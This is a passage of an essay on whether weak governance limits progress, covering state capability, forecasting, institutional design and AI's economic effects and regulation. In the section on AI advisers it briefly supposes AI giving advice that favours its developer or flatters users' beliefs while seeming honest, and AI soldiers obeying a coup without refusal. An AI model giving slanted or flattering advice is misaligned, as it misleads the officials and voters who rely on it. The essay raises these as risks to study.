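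Donors can easily check whether a country has passed a law, but checking whether officials obey it is much harder. So a minister gets the money if she copies the approved law, but looks as if she is ignoring best practice if she tries something better suited to her country. Once the copied law has brought in money and respect, nobody in charge gains much by making it work. Andrews and his coauthors call this a *capability trap*. They calculated in 2017 that at recent rates of change, only about a dozen of 102 developing countries would have highly capable states by the end of the century. That figure is an extrapolation, and the same method would not have predicted Georgia's police reform.

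Reformers can also ask too much of a weak organization too soon, which Andrews and his coauthors call *premature load bearing*. Suppose a new tax office has 50 trained auditors, and the law requires them to audit 10,000 firms a year. Each auditor would have to finish 200 audits, so they would probably invent some of the results, and honest auditors would then look slow. If the law had started with a lower target, the office might have learned to do 500 audits well, and then 1,000.

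They recommend starting with a problem that local officials admit they have, trying several small solutions, and checking quickly which ones work. This would give governments a little more of the quick feedback that engineers get from testing a wing in a wind tunnel. But most of the evidence for the method comes from case studies, many of them of projects its inventors advised, so it is weaker than the evidence on the post offices.

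### A method that works and that few officials use

The careers organization 80,000 Hours recommends work on how governments and other powerful institutions make decisions. In *Improving decision making in key institutions*, it rates the possible benefits as large because better decisions would help with almost every other problem, including the risk of catastrophe. It guesses that only about 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the most promising approaches, and it considers the problem "moderately tractable".

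These ratings are tentative. The organization describes its research on the subject as shallow, and it is less confident in recommending this work than work on AI safety or nuclear war, partly because the people it consulted disagreed about what to do. The count of 100 to 1,000 leaves out the many consultants and researchers who help organizations make decisions more generally.

Its most developed example is forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, started a tournament in which teams estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office. The tournament scored each estimate by squaring its error, so lower scores were better. If a forecaster gave an event a 60 percent chance and it happened, her error was 0.4 and her score was 0.16.

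This way of scoring also shows why groups do well. Suppose another forecaster had said 90 percent, for a score of 0.01. Their two scores average 0.085. But if they average their forecasts first, they get 75 percent, which scores 0.0625. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and it scores better whenever the forecasters disagree.

The winning team, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by around 10 percent, and working in teams helped too. The researchers then grouped the best 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams, which did better still. According to Tetlock, the project's combined forecasts beat the tournament's control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent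 in the second.

This improvement takes few resources, and researchers have tested it by experiment, which is rare in governance. But most of the questions they tested had clear answers within about a year. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody has shown that forecasters can do reliably well on vaguer questions or over longer periods, which matter more for a good future.

The bigger disappointment is how little governments have used forecasting. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about ten years and closed it in 2020. An analyst who gives a coup an 80 percent chance, instead of writing that it "may" happen, makes her mistakes easier to see and gets little in return. 80,000 Hours suspects that overcoming obstacles like this may matter more than inventing better techniques.

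### Designs that few countries have tried

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* that the world's governments follow only a few basic designs. He lists several others that seem worth trying. A country could pick 1,000 citizens at random, pay them to study the candidates for several months, and let them choose the president. It could give each legislator an equal share of the budget to spend, so that a group with 20 percent of the votes would control 20 percent of the money instead of none. Or it could require voters to choose a new constitution every so many years.

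Countries rarely write constitutions, and they can normally change an existing one only by its own rules. Karnofsky therefore thinks experts should work out better designs now, in case a new state wants one. He describes this as a small chance of a big win. He admits that a country's habits and the kind of people in charge may matter as much as its formal rules, so a clever design might not work as intended.

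A few governments have tried milder versions. In 2016 Ireland chose an assembly of 99 citizens at random to discuss abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades because it divided their voters. After five weekends of hearings, 64 percent of them voted to allow abortion for any reason, generally with limits on how late in pregnancy. In a 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly let politicians act without being the first to take a position, which might reduce pandering on other subjects too. But it only gave advice, so we can learn little from it about how well randomly chosen citizens would govern.

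### Better at what?

All of this assumes that a more capable government is a good thing, which depends on the government's aims. People who work on institutions distinguish *value-neutral* improvement, which makes an institution better at achieving whatever aims it has, from *value-oriented* improvement, which gives it better aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good. Forecasting training is value-neutral, since it would help a health ministry and a secret police force equally. Wales has an official who speaks up for future generations, which is a value-oriented reform because it is an attempt to change the government's aims.

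A simple way to estimate an institution's effect is to multiply its aims by its skill. Suppose aims run from −1 to 1 and skill from 0 to 1, and a health ministry scores 0.8 for its aims while an equally powerful secret police force scores −0.6. Raising the skill of both from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.08 units of good and 0.06 units of harm, for a net gain of 0.02. Raising only the ministry's skill would do four times as much net good. If the police force were twice as powerful, raising the skill of both would do more harm than good.

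The Netherlands had one of the best population registers in Europe before the Second World War. It recorded each person's address and religion and helped officials run public services. After Germany invaded in 1940, the civil servant in charge of it, Jacob Lentz, designed an identity card that was extremely hard to forge, and his office helped compile a list of the country's Jews. The Germans and their collaborators murdered about 75 percent of Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Historians also blame other causes, including the type of German administration and the lack of places to hide. But the register clearly made the killing easier, and in 1943 members of the Dutch resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry to destroy its records.

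Lentz seems to have been proud of his work as an administrator. His office would have scored high on most measures of good government that economists use, such as accurate records and low turnover.

Georgia is a less extreme example. The government that ended bribery on the roads also made it much easier to put people in prison. The number of prisoners rose from about 6,000 in 2003 to about 24,000 in 2011, and the courts acquitted almost nobody. In September 2012 television stations broadcast videos of guards torturing prisoners, and Saakashvili's party lost the election two weeks later. The voters' ability to remove the government was important. A reformer worried about bad aims can strengthen elections, courts and the free press as well as officials' skills, so that other people can stop a capable government when it goes wrong.

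People also disagree about which aims are good, which makes value-oriented reform more controversial. The Washington Times (2026) counts the closure of USAID among DOGE's "indisputable and significant successes". The journalist Nicholas Kristof, quoted in The Fiscal Times, estimates that American aid had been saving a life about every ten seconds. Both agree that DOGE closed the agency, so more data on how efficiently it did so wouldn't settle their disagreement.

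I think the objection is a good reason to be selective about which parts of government to make more capable, but not to give up. Most governments spend most of their money on things like schools, pensions, roads and hospitals, where greater skill usually helps. The case for greater skill is much weaker for police and intelligence agencies that nobody can hold to account.

### Reform compared with research

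Neither reform nor research is reliably faster. Britain made its central bank independent within a week of an election, and Georgia replaced its traffic police in about a year, while a new drug typically takes more than ten years to develop. But the Pendleton Act took 18 years to pass and decades more to cover most federal jobs. Reforms are also harder to copy than inventions. Georgia's success did not directly improve policing in Armenia. Reforms are easier to lose too, because a government can repeal them, as Turkey in effect did, while people rarely forget how to make something like a vaccine.

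Costs are harder to compare. In 2020, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated the return on research with a short calculation. The United States spends about 2.7 percent of its income each year on research and development, and productivity grows by about 1.8 percent a year. If research causes all of that growth, each year's spending makes every later year 1.8 percent richer. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that permanent gain is worth 1.8 / 5, or 36 percent of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of about $13 for each dollar spent. Research doesn't cause all growth, and its benefits take time to arrive, but even with cautious assumptions they found it difficult to get the return below $4.

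Nobody has a similar figure for reform. The best anyone can do is calculate how likely a campaign must be to succeed to match a given return. Best and his colleagues estimate that better government buyers could save Russia about $10 billion a year. If a $10 million campaign could bring about a reform worth that much, and we count only the first year's savings, it would need a 0.4 percent chance of success to match a return of $4 per dollar, and a 1.3 percent chance to match $13. Both chances are low, but nobody knows whether such campaigns usually have a 5 percent chance or a 0.05 percent chance, because people write about the ones that succeeded and forget most of the others.

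The chance of success must also vary widely from one reform to another. Zambia's health ministry attracted better recruits by rewording a job advertisement, a change that threatened nobody. A campaign to change how the United States elects its Congress would need the votes of people who won under the present system.

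## Does rapid progress in AI change the answer?

Since late 2022, AI has improved enormously, while courts, hospitals, schools and elections have changed much less. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, of which Anthropic is one. He compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

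Rapid progress in AI can serve as a test of the claim that governance is the bottleneck, because technology has jumped while governance has hardly moved. If technology goes from 4 to 40 while governance stays at 1, the value of the future under the harmonic mean rises only from 1.6 to 1.95, or 22 percent. Doubling governance would then nearly double it, to 3.81. If the claim is right, AI should make people only a little better off until institutions improve. Small gains wouldn't prove the claim, though, because anything else that AI can't easily speed up, such as how fast cells grow or people learn new habits, would limit the gains in the same way.

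### The slow half of the economy

In *The economic impact of AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add only a quarter to half a percentage point to yearly American growth. He argued that the development of South Korea, China and India had already brought a vast amount of human intelligence into the world economy, yet American growth was higher on average in the 1960s than it has been recently.

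AI is far more capable now than it was in 2023, but Cowen's forecast has hardly changed. TBPN Digest (2026) gives his central figure as half a percentage point of extra annual growth, with a full point possible. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote in which he said that "human bottlenecks" would hold growth to about 2.5 percent a year, up from 2. At that rate Americans would be about 5 percent richer after ten years than they would be with 2 percent growth, and about 16 percent richer after thirty.

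The main reason Cowen (2025) gives in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* is that work that doesn't become more productive gets relatively more expensive, as with Nelson's schools. Suppose half of all spending goes to fast sectors, where productivity grows by 3 percent a year, and half to slow ones, where it grows by 1 percent. The economy then grows by 2 percent. If AI raises growth in the fast sectors to 4 percent, the economy grows by 2.5 percent. But the fast sectors' products also get cheaper, and people may spend the savings on medical care and tuition. Once the fast sectors' share of spending falls to a third, growth is back to 2 percent.

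The slow half of the economy, in Cowen's account, consists of government, nonprofits, higher education and much of health care. He thinks AI mostly saves the people who work there a little time, some of which they take as leisure. Governments run or subsidize much of this half, so his forecast is partly about governance.

The comparison with Asia is weaker than it looks. Ideas have become harder to find, as Jones showed with computer chips, so American growth might have fallen further without the new engineers. Educating them also took decades, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model almost immediately.

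### From a model to a changed workplace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow gains, but they base this on how earlier technologies spread. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates inventing a method from building useful products, and both from *diffusion*, in which people adopt those products and change how they work. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the language model is the invention and a code editor built on it is the product. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

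AI companies usually advertise their models' test scores, which measure progress in the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor think the use of AI lags behind its capability by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations and regulators limit how fast AI can spread.

Such delays can also happen without regulation. American power stations opened in the 1880s, but electricity did little for factory productivity until the 1920s. The economist Paul David explained that owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned factories so that each machine had its own motor, which no law had stopped them from doing earlier.

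*AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI similar to past technologies. This is a fair criticism because AI can plan how to use AI, unlike a dynamo, which couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. However, AI can't make the people involved, such as a hospital's staff, agree to the plan.

### What more intelligence can't speed up

Amodei is much more optimistic, although his framework is close to Cowen's. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what would limit them, much as an air force with plenty of pilots may lack planes. He lists five limits:

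- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict
- constraints from people, including laws, habits and the behavior of governments
- the laws of physics

Only one of these limits is about governance, and he thinks the others matter more in the early stages of biological research. He still expects AI to make major biological discoveries come at least ten times as fast, because a few clever researchers made most of the past ones and could often have made them sooner. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. He also expects AI to find ways around many of the limits, such as by replacing some animal experiments with better laboratory methods.

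Cowen quoted this framework of limits approvingly in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) but wrote that he considers one of them, human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints, "more binding than Dario does".

Amodei is less confident about poor countries, where corruption and poverty reinforce each other. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year, half from the spread of new technology and half from better economic decisions made with AI. That would raise income per head in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400 in ten years. But the growth from better decisions depends on governments following the AI's advice, which he recognizes as a problem. He also observes that people usually adopt new technologies that they can choose individually, and that the ones societies have really held back, such as nuclear power, mostly needed a collective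 decision.

### Waiting for rules, bodies and readers

AI can move fastest in fields like mathematics, where the work needs little besides thought and computers. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

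Medicine moves more slowly. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In 2025 Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 milliliters on average in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by about 20 milliliters in the placebo group. A trial this small and short can't establish that a drug works, so rentosertib still needs larger and longer trials.

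Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, but a lung drug has to be tested in patients. Because their disease gets worse slowly, the larger trials usually follow each patient for about a year. Finding enough patients takes even longer, and then a regulator reviews the results. Better rules could shorten some of this, but not the time the drug needs to act.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a drug takes twelve years: four to discover, five to test in patients, and three for paperwork and waiting for officials. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls to nine. Eliminating the paperwork and waiting would then save a third of the total instead of a quarter, so governance matters more. But testing in patients takes five of the nine years, so biology is still the largest obstacle.

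The delays caused by biology and by rules are hard to separate completely, because regulators decide how long a trial must last and what counts as success. If AI found a blood test that reliably showed within three months whether a lung drug worked, regulators would still have to decide to trust it. The FDA made that kind of decision for AIDS drugs, but only after years of pressure from patients.

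Scientific publishing has a different shortage, of people able to judge papers. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, stopped taking computer science papers that only survey a field or argue a position, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. AI had made such papers quick to write, and hundreds were arriving every month. A rule like this can only ration the time of the people able to judge them.

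Statistics for the whole economy can't easily separate these causes. Modest growth in output per hour would fit Cowen's forecast, but it would also fit the early years of a much larger change, since growth looked modest in the first decades of electricity too. It also wouldn't show whether rules, biology or learning had held growth back.

### Who decides what AI is for

Acemoglu thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that powerful people choose which technologies a society develops, and that others benefit only when they have enough power to demand a share. Britain's early factories made their owners rich, but most workers' wages hardly rose for decades. A hospital could use AI to help nurses make harder decisions or to employ fewer nurses. That choice moves society along Acemoglu's frontier.

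Taxes can influence whether a firm uses workers or software. In 2020 Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated that American taxes took over 25 percent of the return to labor but only about 5 percent of the return to software and equipment. To simplify, suppose these taxes are surcharges of 25 and 5 percent, and that a worker costs $100 before tax and software that does the same job costs $110. After tax the worker costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the firm buys the software even though it costs more before tax.

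In 2024 Acemoglu also estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He assumed that AI would profitably take over only about 5 percent of tasks, which now looks much too low. His argument about the direction of technical progress doesn't depend on that figure, and if anything it matters more when AI can do more kinds of work.

### Advice that officials could trust

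AI might also improve governance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman argues that journalists, civil servants, politicians and voters all do mental work, the kind that AI should change most. If technology can directly improve government, it makes less sense to score governance and technical progress separately.

Shulman's main example is Covid-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. He thinks spending $100 billion in a year to prevent a pandemic the next year would have been worthwhile, and that trustworthy AI forecasts could have made this obvious to leaders. Officials in Wuhan who feared for their careers could have reported the outbreak and defended themselves by pointing to the AI's advice. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept others from testing while its own test was faulty. The president could have learned from an AI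 adviser how this delay would affect his chances of reelection, and which official or rule to change. He could have received similar advice about challenge trials.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that politics is often about power rather than knowledge, and that an opposition party might ask its own AI how to slow the vaccine down until after the election. Shulman replies that many people would find this disgusting if they knew about it, and that AI could help them find out. If even 5 percent of voters switched parties because of such information, politicians would have to care.

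In the pandering model, this would work only if voters became likely enough to learn the truth before the election. Officials in the model already know which action is right, so a better adviser would not make them more likely to take it. In the earlier example, well-meaning officials stopped pandering once the chance that voters would learn the truth rose above 25 percent. If AI that voters trusted raised that chance from 10 to 30 percent, these officials would start doing the right thing, but officials with bad aims would not do so until it passed 50 percent. An adviser that only officials can consult might even help them pander more skillfully.

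| Why an official fails | What trusted AI advice could do |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know what works | Help a lot if the evidence exists, less if somebody still has to run a slow experiment |
| She fears blame for a visible mistake | Protect her, if her superiors accept the advice as an excuse |
| She panders | Help if voters see the advice and believe it in time |
| Her voters or allies benefit from a bad policy | Suggest a deal, but not make them accept it |
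| She has bad aims | Make her more effective |

Trust in AI advice is a large problem. Shulman imagines officials asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that favors OpenAI. He suggests that leaders could rely on systems their own allies had built or audited, but people with different politics would then need to find that their separate systems agreed. Many people also prefer news that flatters their side, and he thinks they might choose an AI that protects their beliefs while seeming honest. His best guess is still that AI will do much more to spread the truth than to hide it.

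In a 2025 profile, 80,000 Hours recommended that some people work on AI tools for forecasting, checking facts and negotiating, so that the tools are ready before the hardest decisions about AI have to be made. But American intelligence agencies had a prediction market that worked and dropped it, which is a warning that cheaper and better forecasts won't give officials a reason to use them.

### When nobody has to say yes

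A ruler with bad aims has always needed other people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each of whom has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, there is about a 12 percent chance that all 20 obey. A building project that needs 20 approvals can fail for the same reason, but here the obstacles protect people. If AI systems that always obey replace the commanders, the chance that all 20 orders are obeyed rises to 100 percent.

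Shulman raises this danger in the same interview. Democracies survive partly because losing parties expect decent treatment and another chance, and partly because soldiers might not go along with a coup. He wants military and police AI to refuse illegal orders, and he wants rival parties to audit it together and approve its rules by a large majority. Those rules would be hard to write. In several Latin American crises, the president and congress each claimed to be acting lawfully, and the army had to pick a side. An AI army would need instructions for such a case in advance.

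AI like this would make the aims of the politicians or company executives who control it matter more. Good and bad officials alike could get their decisions carried out without the usual confusion and resistance. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy the way he expects it to favor health, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. AI would therefore strengthen both the case for selecting leaders well and Madison's case for not relying on good selection.

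### A developer asks for rules

Amodei now argues that companies like his need public rules soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, says the risks depend on the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it". Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

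*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the law Amodei proposes for *frontier* models, the most capable ones. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block it. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A much stronger model could not help develop its successors until a waiting period had passed, and the law would moderate how fast the whole industry's models improve.

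Amodei bases his case for a law on companies' incentives. Even if most companies are careful, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, and careful companies lose ground to their rivals. Anthropic says it now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on making models more capable. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A company would accept a longer delay if its competitors had to accept it too.

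David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of testing and paperwork but small ones can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. Amodei's rules are for frontier models, which few startups train, so the burden on startups depends largely on which models the law covers. A high threshold protects small companies, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

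The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous and that rules can change what companies find profitable. But he doesn't want Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to set the pace, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to have other people write the law, but it doesn't show that testing or waiting periods are a bad idea.

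Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage and so has too little reason to prevent it. Sacks thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated, and says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that they are becoming "a panic".

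The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call, and the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House later that month. But by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen had no new laws to report. That is very little time for a legislature (the Pendleton Act took 18 years), but AI can change a great deal in a few months. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects them to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

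Even with a willing president, some obstacles would remain. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks AI is already moving too fast for institutions, but says nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. He expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version once the speed of progress alarms them, unless someone first works out how to define and enforce it.
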